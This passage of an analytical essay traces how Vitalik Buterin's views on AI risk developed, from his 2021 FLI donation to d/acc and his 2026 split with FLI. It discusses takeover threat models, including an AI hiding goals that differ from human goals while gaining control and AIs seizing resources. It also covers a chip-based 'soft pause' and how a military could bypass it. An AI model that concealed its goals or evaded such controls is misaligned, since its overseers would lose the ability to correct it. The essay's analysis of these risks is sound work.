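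The FLI gift is weaker evidence of Buterin's views on AI. He had received the coins without asking for them, expected their price to collapse and did not think FLI could sell them for anything like their paper value, so the gift does not show that he thought AI risk warranted half a billion dollars. He also gave as much of the same coin to COVID relief.

The reasons he remembers for the gift were also broad. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, FLI had pitched him a plan to reduce existential risks from AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and its focus on peace and science appealed to him. He recalled this five years later, while distancing himself from FLI's politics, so he had a motive to stress how much else the plan contained. But FLI's June 2021 announcement supports his account, since most of its examples had nothing to do with AI.

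### "AGI Ruin" and a third world war

Buterin's posts from 2022 are more direct evidence of his beliefs. On 8 or 9 June he shared "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a new essay by Yudkowsky about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Yudkowsky argued that people would have to align the first dangerously powerful AI on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. He thought that no existing method was likely to succeed and that hardly any researchers were working on the parts of the problem that mattered.

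Buterin wanted more people to look at the problem of unfriendly AI. He called it probably the "biggest thing" that could derail humanity over the next one or two centuries, according to Benzinga's *Vitalik Buterin Says 'Unfriendly' AI Bigger Threat Than WW3* (2022).

This went further than anything he is known to have said before. In his 2019 interview with Wiblin, he spent longer on nuclear and biological weapons than on AI. Now he publicly ranked AI first, without an interviewer asking.

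Buterin still gave no probability. The biggest of several risks may be quite small, and "one or two centuries" could mean a machine that nobody alive in 2022 would live to see. Yudkowsky was much gloomier and wrote as though the world were already losing, whereas Buterin recommended that more people work on the problem, which makes most sense if there is time for their work to help. Sharing Yudkowsky's essay shows that Buterin thought it deserved attention, but not that he accepted all of its "lethalities".

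Less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, one of Buterin's followers suggested that a third world war was probably a bigger risk at the moment than AI. Buterin disagreed in a post that Slashdot's *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?* (2022) quotes in full. He thought a really bad war might kill one or two billion people, mostly by disrupting food supplies, but would not end humanity, whereas "a bad AI could truly kill off humanity for good."

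Buterin had made the same argument to Wiblin about disasters that humanity could and could not recover from, although his upper estimate of the deaths had since doubled. He did not quite answer his follower, who had asked about the risk "at the moment", because he was comparing the worst that each disaster could do over a much longer period. Someone could agree with him and still think that a war was the more urgent danger in June 2022.

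Several Slashdot readers were unimpressed. One asked why Buterin's opinion deserved more consideration than that of a drunk at the end of the bar. Buterin had no record of AI research, and his post gave readers no new reason to believe Yudkowsky. But he did have an audience, some of whom had probably never heard of the essay.

### Mars and the other team

In another post, probably from that July, Buterin gave a different reason to worry about AI. He was replying to Alexey Guzey, who ran the research nonprofit New Science and had complained that people who mocked Elon Musk's obsession with Mars overlooked what he had done for AI safety. Musk had, among other things, funded FLI's first grants for AI safety research. In the reply, quoted in Crider's *Vitalik Buterin on Elon Musk, Mars, & AI*, Buterin defended the Mars project itself as an earnest attempt to unite humanity around goals that pit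 people against nature instead of one another. He thought this made people less likely to rush to build an unfriendly AI just "to beat the other team".

Here the danger comes from competition, whereas in Buterin's 2016 essay it came from the difficulty of writing down what people want. A developer might know its system is unsafe and release it anyway because a rival is about to release one. Better mathematics would not be enough to prevent this, since a developer in a hurry may not use it. The rivals would also need some reason to slow down or trust each other.

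It is less clear that Mars would supply one. The most famous space programme was a race between two hostile countries. Musk's career also gives reason for doubt, since he founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, and FLI now lists his SpaceXAI among the companies whose money it refuses. Still, the post is good evidence that by 2022 Buterin saw rivalry between people as one cause of AI risk.

### A critic notices less LessWrong

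In September 2022 David Gerard, a writer known for attacking cryptocurrency, reviewed Buterin's essays and advised journalists not to bother with them. He did credit them with one improvement, "slightly less redigested LessWrong these days". He described LessWrong as people who worry that an AI will turn into Roko's basilisk and who think you should therefore give them money. The basilisk is a thought experiment from a 2010 post on the LessWrong forum, in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Few LessWrong readers took it seriously, and it has little to do with the arguments Buterin had borrowed.

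Gerard may well have been right about the essays. The 2022 essays he discussed were about online communities that hope to become countries and about digital tokens that would record facts about a person. He thought Buterin had exchanged mathematical cranks for social ones, chiefly the economist Glen Weyl.

But Buterin had not lost interest in LessWrong's ideas. He had shared "AGI Ruin" three months before Gerard wrote. Two weeks after sharing it, he posted that he wanted the world to be more like dath ilan, a parallel Earth that Yudkowsky invented for his fiction. In Buterin's description, rich people there show off by supporting public goods instead of wasting money. The post had nothing to do with AI, as Fortune (2022) reported. He was encouraging people to give to Gitcoin, a platform that funds blockchain projects. By then, his concern about AI appeared mainly in short posts and donations,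 so a reader who followed only his long essays could easily have concluded that he had moved on.

Gerard argued more broadly that the essays served as marketing for Ethereum, whatever Buterin believed. That explanation fits the posts about AI badly, because neither the warning about unfriendly AI nor the reply about world war gave anybody a reason to buy ether.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Buterin published "My techno-optimism" a year later. There is less evidence of his views on AI risk from the months between than from the summer of 2022. In the spring of 2023 he organised Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro, and that summer he gave a long interview to the Indian podcast *The Seen and the Unseen* for an episode titled "Vitalik Buterin Fights the Dragon-Tyrant". The interview dates from about August, since he mentions the excitement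 "last week" over LK-99, a material that some researchers had wrongly announced as a room-temperature superconductor.

The dragon in the title comes from a fable by Bostrom, where it stands for death. Buterin had read a book about ending ageing when he was thirteen and had seen it as an engineering problem ever since. He expected people to come "pretty close" to eternal life in some form over the next century. He thought many intuitions about what is natural, or too complicated to change responsibly, would be basically correct until the moment they stopped being correct.

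He was more worried about politics. Asked about tribalism, he said the most dangerous tribes were existing countries, not groups on the internet, because countries shape people from childhood through schools and everything around them. He hoped that people with loyalties across borders, such as those in cryptocurrency, might help moderate a conflict. This resembles his argument about Mars, though here he was talking about wars between countries, not a race to build AI.

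His clearest comment on AI from this period is in Tutova's (2023) interview, *It’s been a year since Ethereum completed its switch*, which Fortune published on 28 November, the day after the essay. The conversation must be at least a month older, because Buterin calls Milojko Spajić the "likely new prime minister of Montenegro", and Spajić took office at the end of October.

Buterin told Tutova that AI was "obviously super important" and hard to think about because nobody could predict where it would go. He expected enormous gains in productivity and questions about what role people would have. He also worried about a world controlled by AI whose goals were completely different from human goals "in a way that's difficult to detect at first". He said this could lead to "very bad things" but didn't give a probability.

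Detection matters because an AI with hidden goals might do what people ask for years while they hand it more and more control. This is closer to the older LessWrong argument about a machine that only seems friendly than to the 2016 cancer example, in which an AI does something terrible because it follows a badly written instruction.

Despite his concerns, Buterin used ChatGPT to write code and help with foreign grammar, and image generators for his posts and slides. He said that AI increased his productivity "by quite a bit". He didn't think blockchains had much to offer AI. People had tried hard to connect the two fields, he said, but the overlap was "less than it seems". He did mention that DAOs might one day govern AIs and their training.

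When Tutova asked whom he admired, the people he named included Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky, and several of his Ethereum colleagues. *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese science-fiction story about a threat from space, fascinated him, but he disliked its assumption that the world is so dangerous that five big countries must settle everything without the others. "That's not the kind of world that I want," he said.

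## What the 2023 essay kept and what it changed

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues at length that technology has done far more good than harm, so delaying it does harm, but he treats AI as an exception. His chart of life expectancy over the past century keeps rising apart from dips during the two world wars. He argues that AI may not belong with the printing press and the aeroplane because it is "a new type of mind" that could overtake ours, and that a better comparison might be humans surpassing monkeys.

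Two events that autumn prompted the essay. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in praise of markets and growth, and Fortune (2023) described Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response. In November OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Buterin gave a more personal reason in a second interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours in March 2024. He had wanted to make sure that his beliefs about crypto and about AI safety did not rest on incompatible hidden assumptions.

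His answer was d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and prefer those that work without a central authority. He cited Switzerland, which had very little central power and survived among aggressive neighbours with the help of its mountains. The essay covered four kinds of defence: sturdier physical infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and tools for spotting scams and falsehoods.

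| | Before November 2023 | In the essay |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the risk** | Probably the "biggest thing" that could derail humanity in the next century or two; no probability | Extinction is a serious possibility; others' estimates, none of his own |
| **Route to disaster** | A badly written or hidden goal; a race between rivals | An AI that seizes resources; rulers who no longer need other people; humans as pets |
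| **Remedy** | Alignment research, delay, independent teams | Defensive technology, open source, merging with AI |
| **Governments** | Fear of a totalitarian world government, in connection with bioweapons | The same fear about AI, but some interest in a ban |
| **AI safety organisations** | Donor to MIRI and FLI | Accepts much of their argument, doubts their message |

### How large a risk, and how soon

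The essay's main figure comes from a 2022 survey in which, Buterin reports, machine learning researchers on average saw a 5 to 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone. He says this is about the same as a person's chance of dying from something like an injury rather than illness. He calls the argument that AI could cause extinction speculative, but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and is worth worrying about "at least a little bit". This is milder than his 2022 posts, perhaps because he was also writing for people who found the subject absurd.

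In the March 2024 interview, Wiblin reminded Buterin that the year before he had put the probability of "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at about 10 per cent. Buterin did not dispute this and said his estimate had since fallen to perhaps 9 or 8 per cent. The quoted phrase covers more than extinction, and neither man gave a date by which the disaster would have to happen. The figure also does not show what Buterin thought in 2016 or 2022.

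Buterin had lowered his estimate because AI seemed to have improved less in the past year than in the year before. He thought progress might have slowed because developers had made a jump in spending that they could not repeat. Wiblin objected that GPT-4 had cost around $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford. Companies went on to spend vastly more, so Wiblin's objection has held up better than Buterin's theory.

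He was also very unsure about timing, and gave some weight to superintelligence arriving in five years, in 50 and in 500. Timing matters for d/acc because better vaccines and safer software take decades to spread. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he called this timing problem the most compelling criticism of his first essay (Buterin, 2025). AI safety advocates had told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so "we also have to slow down the bad". (Bitcoinist attributed this view to Buterin, but he was summarising his critics.) He did not adopt their forecast, but asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the timeline as short as five years.

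### Losing to an AI, or to its owners

The essay argues that AI could cause human extinction because of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paperclip story that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and protect itself. Almost any instruction would therefore cause trouble, not just a careless one like that in Buterin's 2016 cancer example. He still thought human values were too hard to write down. He says an explicit goal of loving and protecting people would fail as soon as the AI faced an unexpected situation.

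The essay then discusses at length a disaster in which the AI obeys its owners perfectly. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even despotic empires left people some freedom. Rulers could not watch everyone, and they depended on local officials who had their own ideas. AI could remove both limits. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, or 200,000 customers per employee, and he feared that 500 people could one day control a whole country in the same way. He gave Wiblin an existing example from Russia, where the authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them days or months later.

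War worried him for the same reason. A dictator has to persuade human soldiers to fight, but robots would not hesitate. Buterin credits people who refused or hesitated with preventing nuclear wars and saving lives during the Holocaust. In 2014 he had preferred code to corruptible people. By 2023 he had come to value the people inside an institution partly because they can disobey, though he does not mention the contrast with his earlier view.

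In the third disaster, people live comfortably as the pets of AIs. When Buterin asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where people live in luxury alongside AIs called Minds. In his reading, the Minds make all the important decisions and the humans are effectively pets. He did not think people could avoid this just by keeping the right to give AIs orders. He suggested that if you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old, you could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set you free.

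Wiblin was less troubled by the prospect of humans as pets. He had enjoyed childhood, when other people took care of things he did not understand, and could imagine enjoying something similar. Buterin accepted that people differ, but pointed to multimillionaires who could retire and choose to keep working. Whether this outcome would be a catastrophe is therefore partly a question of taste, and it is unclear whether Buterin's 8 or 9 per cent included it.

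### Why a balance of AIs might not last

Someone who fears concentrated power might want many companies and countries to build AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and is sympathetic, but his experience with Ethereum made him doubt that the balance would last. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, had fallen from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people had worked to reduce it. He noted that many ordinary markets have also turned out to be natural monopolies.

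He told Wiblin that AIs could be harder to balance than markets. He said that if all of them grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. (This is true only if they all grow at the same rate.) But if an AI improves faster as it becomes more capable, a small lead turns into a large one. Suppose each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one starts 10 per cent ahead. By the time the weaker AI's capability has grown tenfold, the leader's has grown a hundredfold, making it eleven times as capable as its rival.

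The obvious weakness in Buterin's 2019 idea of making smart agents compete was that they might collude. He added a second weakness in the 2023 essay, which is that one agent might win.

### Defence first, then merging

D/acc offers a way out of Buterin's 2019 bioweapons dilemma between a totalitarian world government and the end of cities, though he does not present it as an answer to that dilemma. He says he learned about air filters, early detection and nasal vaccines through the projects of Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease that received part of his Shiba Inu money. He told Wiblin that this had been "a bit of an accident".

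In the interview he imagined a plague that kills 45 per cent of those it infects and that each patient passes on to 18 others. He thought air filters and ultraviolet light could cut that number to nine or fewer. At nine the disease would still spread explosively, so the plan also depends on detecting it early and making a vaccine within days or weeks. He wanted a defence like this, which would not require a government to inspect every laboratory.

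The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to relying on defence because AI will probably speed up research in every field at once, and if even one field turns out to favour attackers, that could be enough to destroy humanity. Buterin replied that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but war as a whole has not clearly come to favour attackers. This argument works for wars that people survive, but if a single invention could kill everyone quickly, there would be no time for progress elsewhere to compensate. Buterin conceded that the transition might be rough and that some fields might have to slow down.

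He was more confident about software. If attackers and defenders both have an AI that finds every bug, developers will run it before they publish, and the result could be code with no bugs. His own analysis of The DAO is a reason for caution, because an AI could catch the flaw that the attacker exploited only if somebody told it what the contract was supposed to do.

Buterin admits in the essay that none of these defences deals with superintelligence. To address it, he proposes building tools that work closely with people instead of AIs that act alone. The first step might be an AI version of Photoshop in which artist and machine keep correcting each other. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds. He hopes an open-source movement will lead this work, because the devices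 would read and write people's thoughts. He also thinks this approach would be safer, because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to leave the planning to the machine.

Wiblin called this a false hope. A machine built to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not have a bird inside it, and he thought a human brain would slow down a superintelligence in the same way. Buterin answered that flight is easy to define, whereas success in our world often depends on politics and deception, which human minds evolved to handle. He added that AIs already learn from human-made text and video. That shows that an AI needs people's work while it is learning, but not that it needs a living person attached to it afterwards. Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually eliminate the human part.

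### Governments and the "soft pause"

Many people who worry about AI want one international body to build or control it. Buterin thought such a body could easily become a world government, and that hardly anyone would trust it. He had run nine polls across three platforms, asking whether people would prefer that one group have a monopoly on advanced AI for ten years or that everyone wait ten years for it. The majority chose to wait in every poll. Most respondents were presumably his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

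The polls led him to ask whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few companies. He suggested that governments could require the models they still allowed to be open source. But elsewhere in the essay he said that only a powerful world government could stop every small group with a few graphics chips from developing advanced AI, so without such a government a ban could only delay it.

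By March 2024 he was suggesting more modest measures, such as having regulators exempt any model small enough to run on a consumer's own computer. He also liked the British government's approach of learning how to evaluate models first and regulating later, because a government that acts too early will "cry wolf" and lose public support. His main fear was that people would try to seize any organisation strong enough to enforce a global pause and use it to ban other things, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent.

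In his January 2025 essay, Buterin discusses SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the many critics who said it threatened open source, but he thought it was too closely fitted to the AI of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. Laws of this kind would also exempt militaries, which he considered the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

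His first proposal is legal liability. If users had to pay for the damage their AI caused, they would want AIs that follow instructions closely, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind". Since many users could not afford to pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable. More unusually, he suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to improve their security. Liability could discourage many smaller accidents, but it is less useful against extinction because no one would be left to sue.

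If liability was not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He calls this a "soft pause", to be used only if AI began to show signs of catastrophic danger. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

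The design fits his fear of concentrated power well, because any of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign, but none could give itself an advantage. It has the same weakness he had identified in SB-1047. A military that made its own chips could leave the component out and gain a lead over everyone else during the pause.

### An old programme or a new question?

d/acc seems to continue what Buterin had believed for years, and he has drawn some of the links himself. He uses Ethereum to explain why a balance between AIs might fail, counts blockchains and cryptography among the defensive technologies, and wrote in 2025 that the values behind Ethereum could apply to the wider world.

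Other links to his earlier views are plausible, but Buterin does not draw them. The soft pause resembles the kind of delay that saved The DAO's money and that he recommended to AI researchers in 2016. Yet "My techno-optimism" mentions the rescue only as an example of how a community can measure its members' opinions. His fear that a cure for dangerous technology might be totalitarian also goes back at least to 2019.

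Buterin's views arguably did change, because by 2023 he was trying to solve a different problem. In 2016 he asked how people could control something far cleverer than they are, and hoped that cryptoeconomics would help. In 2023 he said that people probably could not stay in control for long, and suggested making people cleverer instead. He says little about alignment research in the essay, mostly that it lacks economic incentives. Two months later, in *The end of my childhood*, he wrote that his thinking involved less economics than it had ten years before.

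The first reading describes nearly everything in the programme except Buterin's views on superintelligence, which the second describes better. Buterin himself wrote in 2025 that his ideas about superintelligence had "felt disconnected" from the rest of d/acc. He tried to connect them by arguing that technologies that help people survive often also help them thrive. For instance, cheap medical scanners could both help treat disease and lead to better brain-computer interfaces. This argument makes the programme more coherent, but it doesn't show that the interfaces would arrive before superintelligence.

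### Moving away from the campaigners

Buterin was still on good terms with AI safety researchers when he wrote the 2023 essay. He thanked Tallinn and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, for their comments, and described d/acc as a rebranding of an idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He objected to how the movement tried to persuade developers. Its main message to them seemed to be "you should just stop", and he wanted to give them something to build.

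Buterin explained his distance from effective altruism more fully in March 2024. He had learned about it online, from LessWrong, Scott Alexander's blog and GiveWell, and he still believed in that version. The version he associated with Berkeley, where MIRI is based, was more focused on AI. He said he had fully identified as an effective altruist in 2021, but had spread that year's donations widely and given the largest share to public health. He described this as his general approach to life, which was to "half-ass" every sensible philosophy at once.

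In the same interview, he advised people to keep the idea of AI safety as narrow as possible. He argued that countries had agreed to join the United Nations partly because it was weak and did not try to do too much. He also agreed with Wiblin that movements defined by what they oppose tend to become unhealthy, as he had seen in a split among Bitcoin users.

He applied similar reasoning to FLI in his post of 13 March 2026. In the opening, quoted by EtherWorld, he promises to set out both "similarities and differences", so he was not rejecting everything the institute did. But he warned that large political campaigns about AI safety could end in authoritarianism or a worldwide backlash, according to CryptoPotato. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a summary from a cryptocurrency exchange, adds that he thought FLI had moved from broad work on existential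 risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI. He had expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from his coins. This estimate is easier to believe because he had told Wiblin much the same about the Indian fund two years earlier, when he was not trying to distance himself from anyone.

BingX also reports a technical objection from Buterin, that safeguards inside AI models and gene-synthesis machines were too fragile to rely on. This follows from d/acc, since a filter in one company's model doesn't stop people from using a rival's model without one, while clean air protects people no matter who made the virus. But the soft pause he proposed in 2025 also depends on a safeguard inside a machine. That safeguard might be sturdier, because a chip is harder to alter than software, but it would have to withstand governments with strong reasons to break it.
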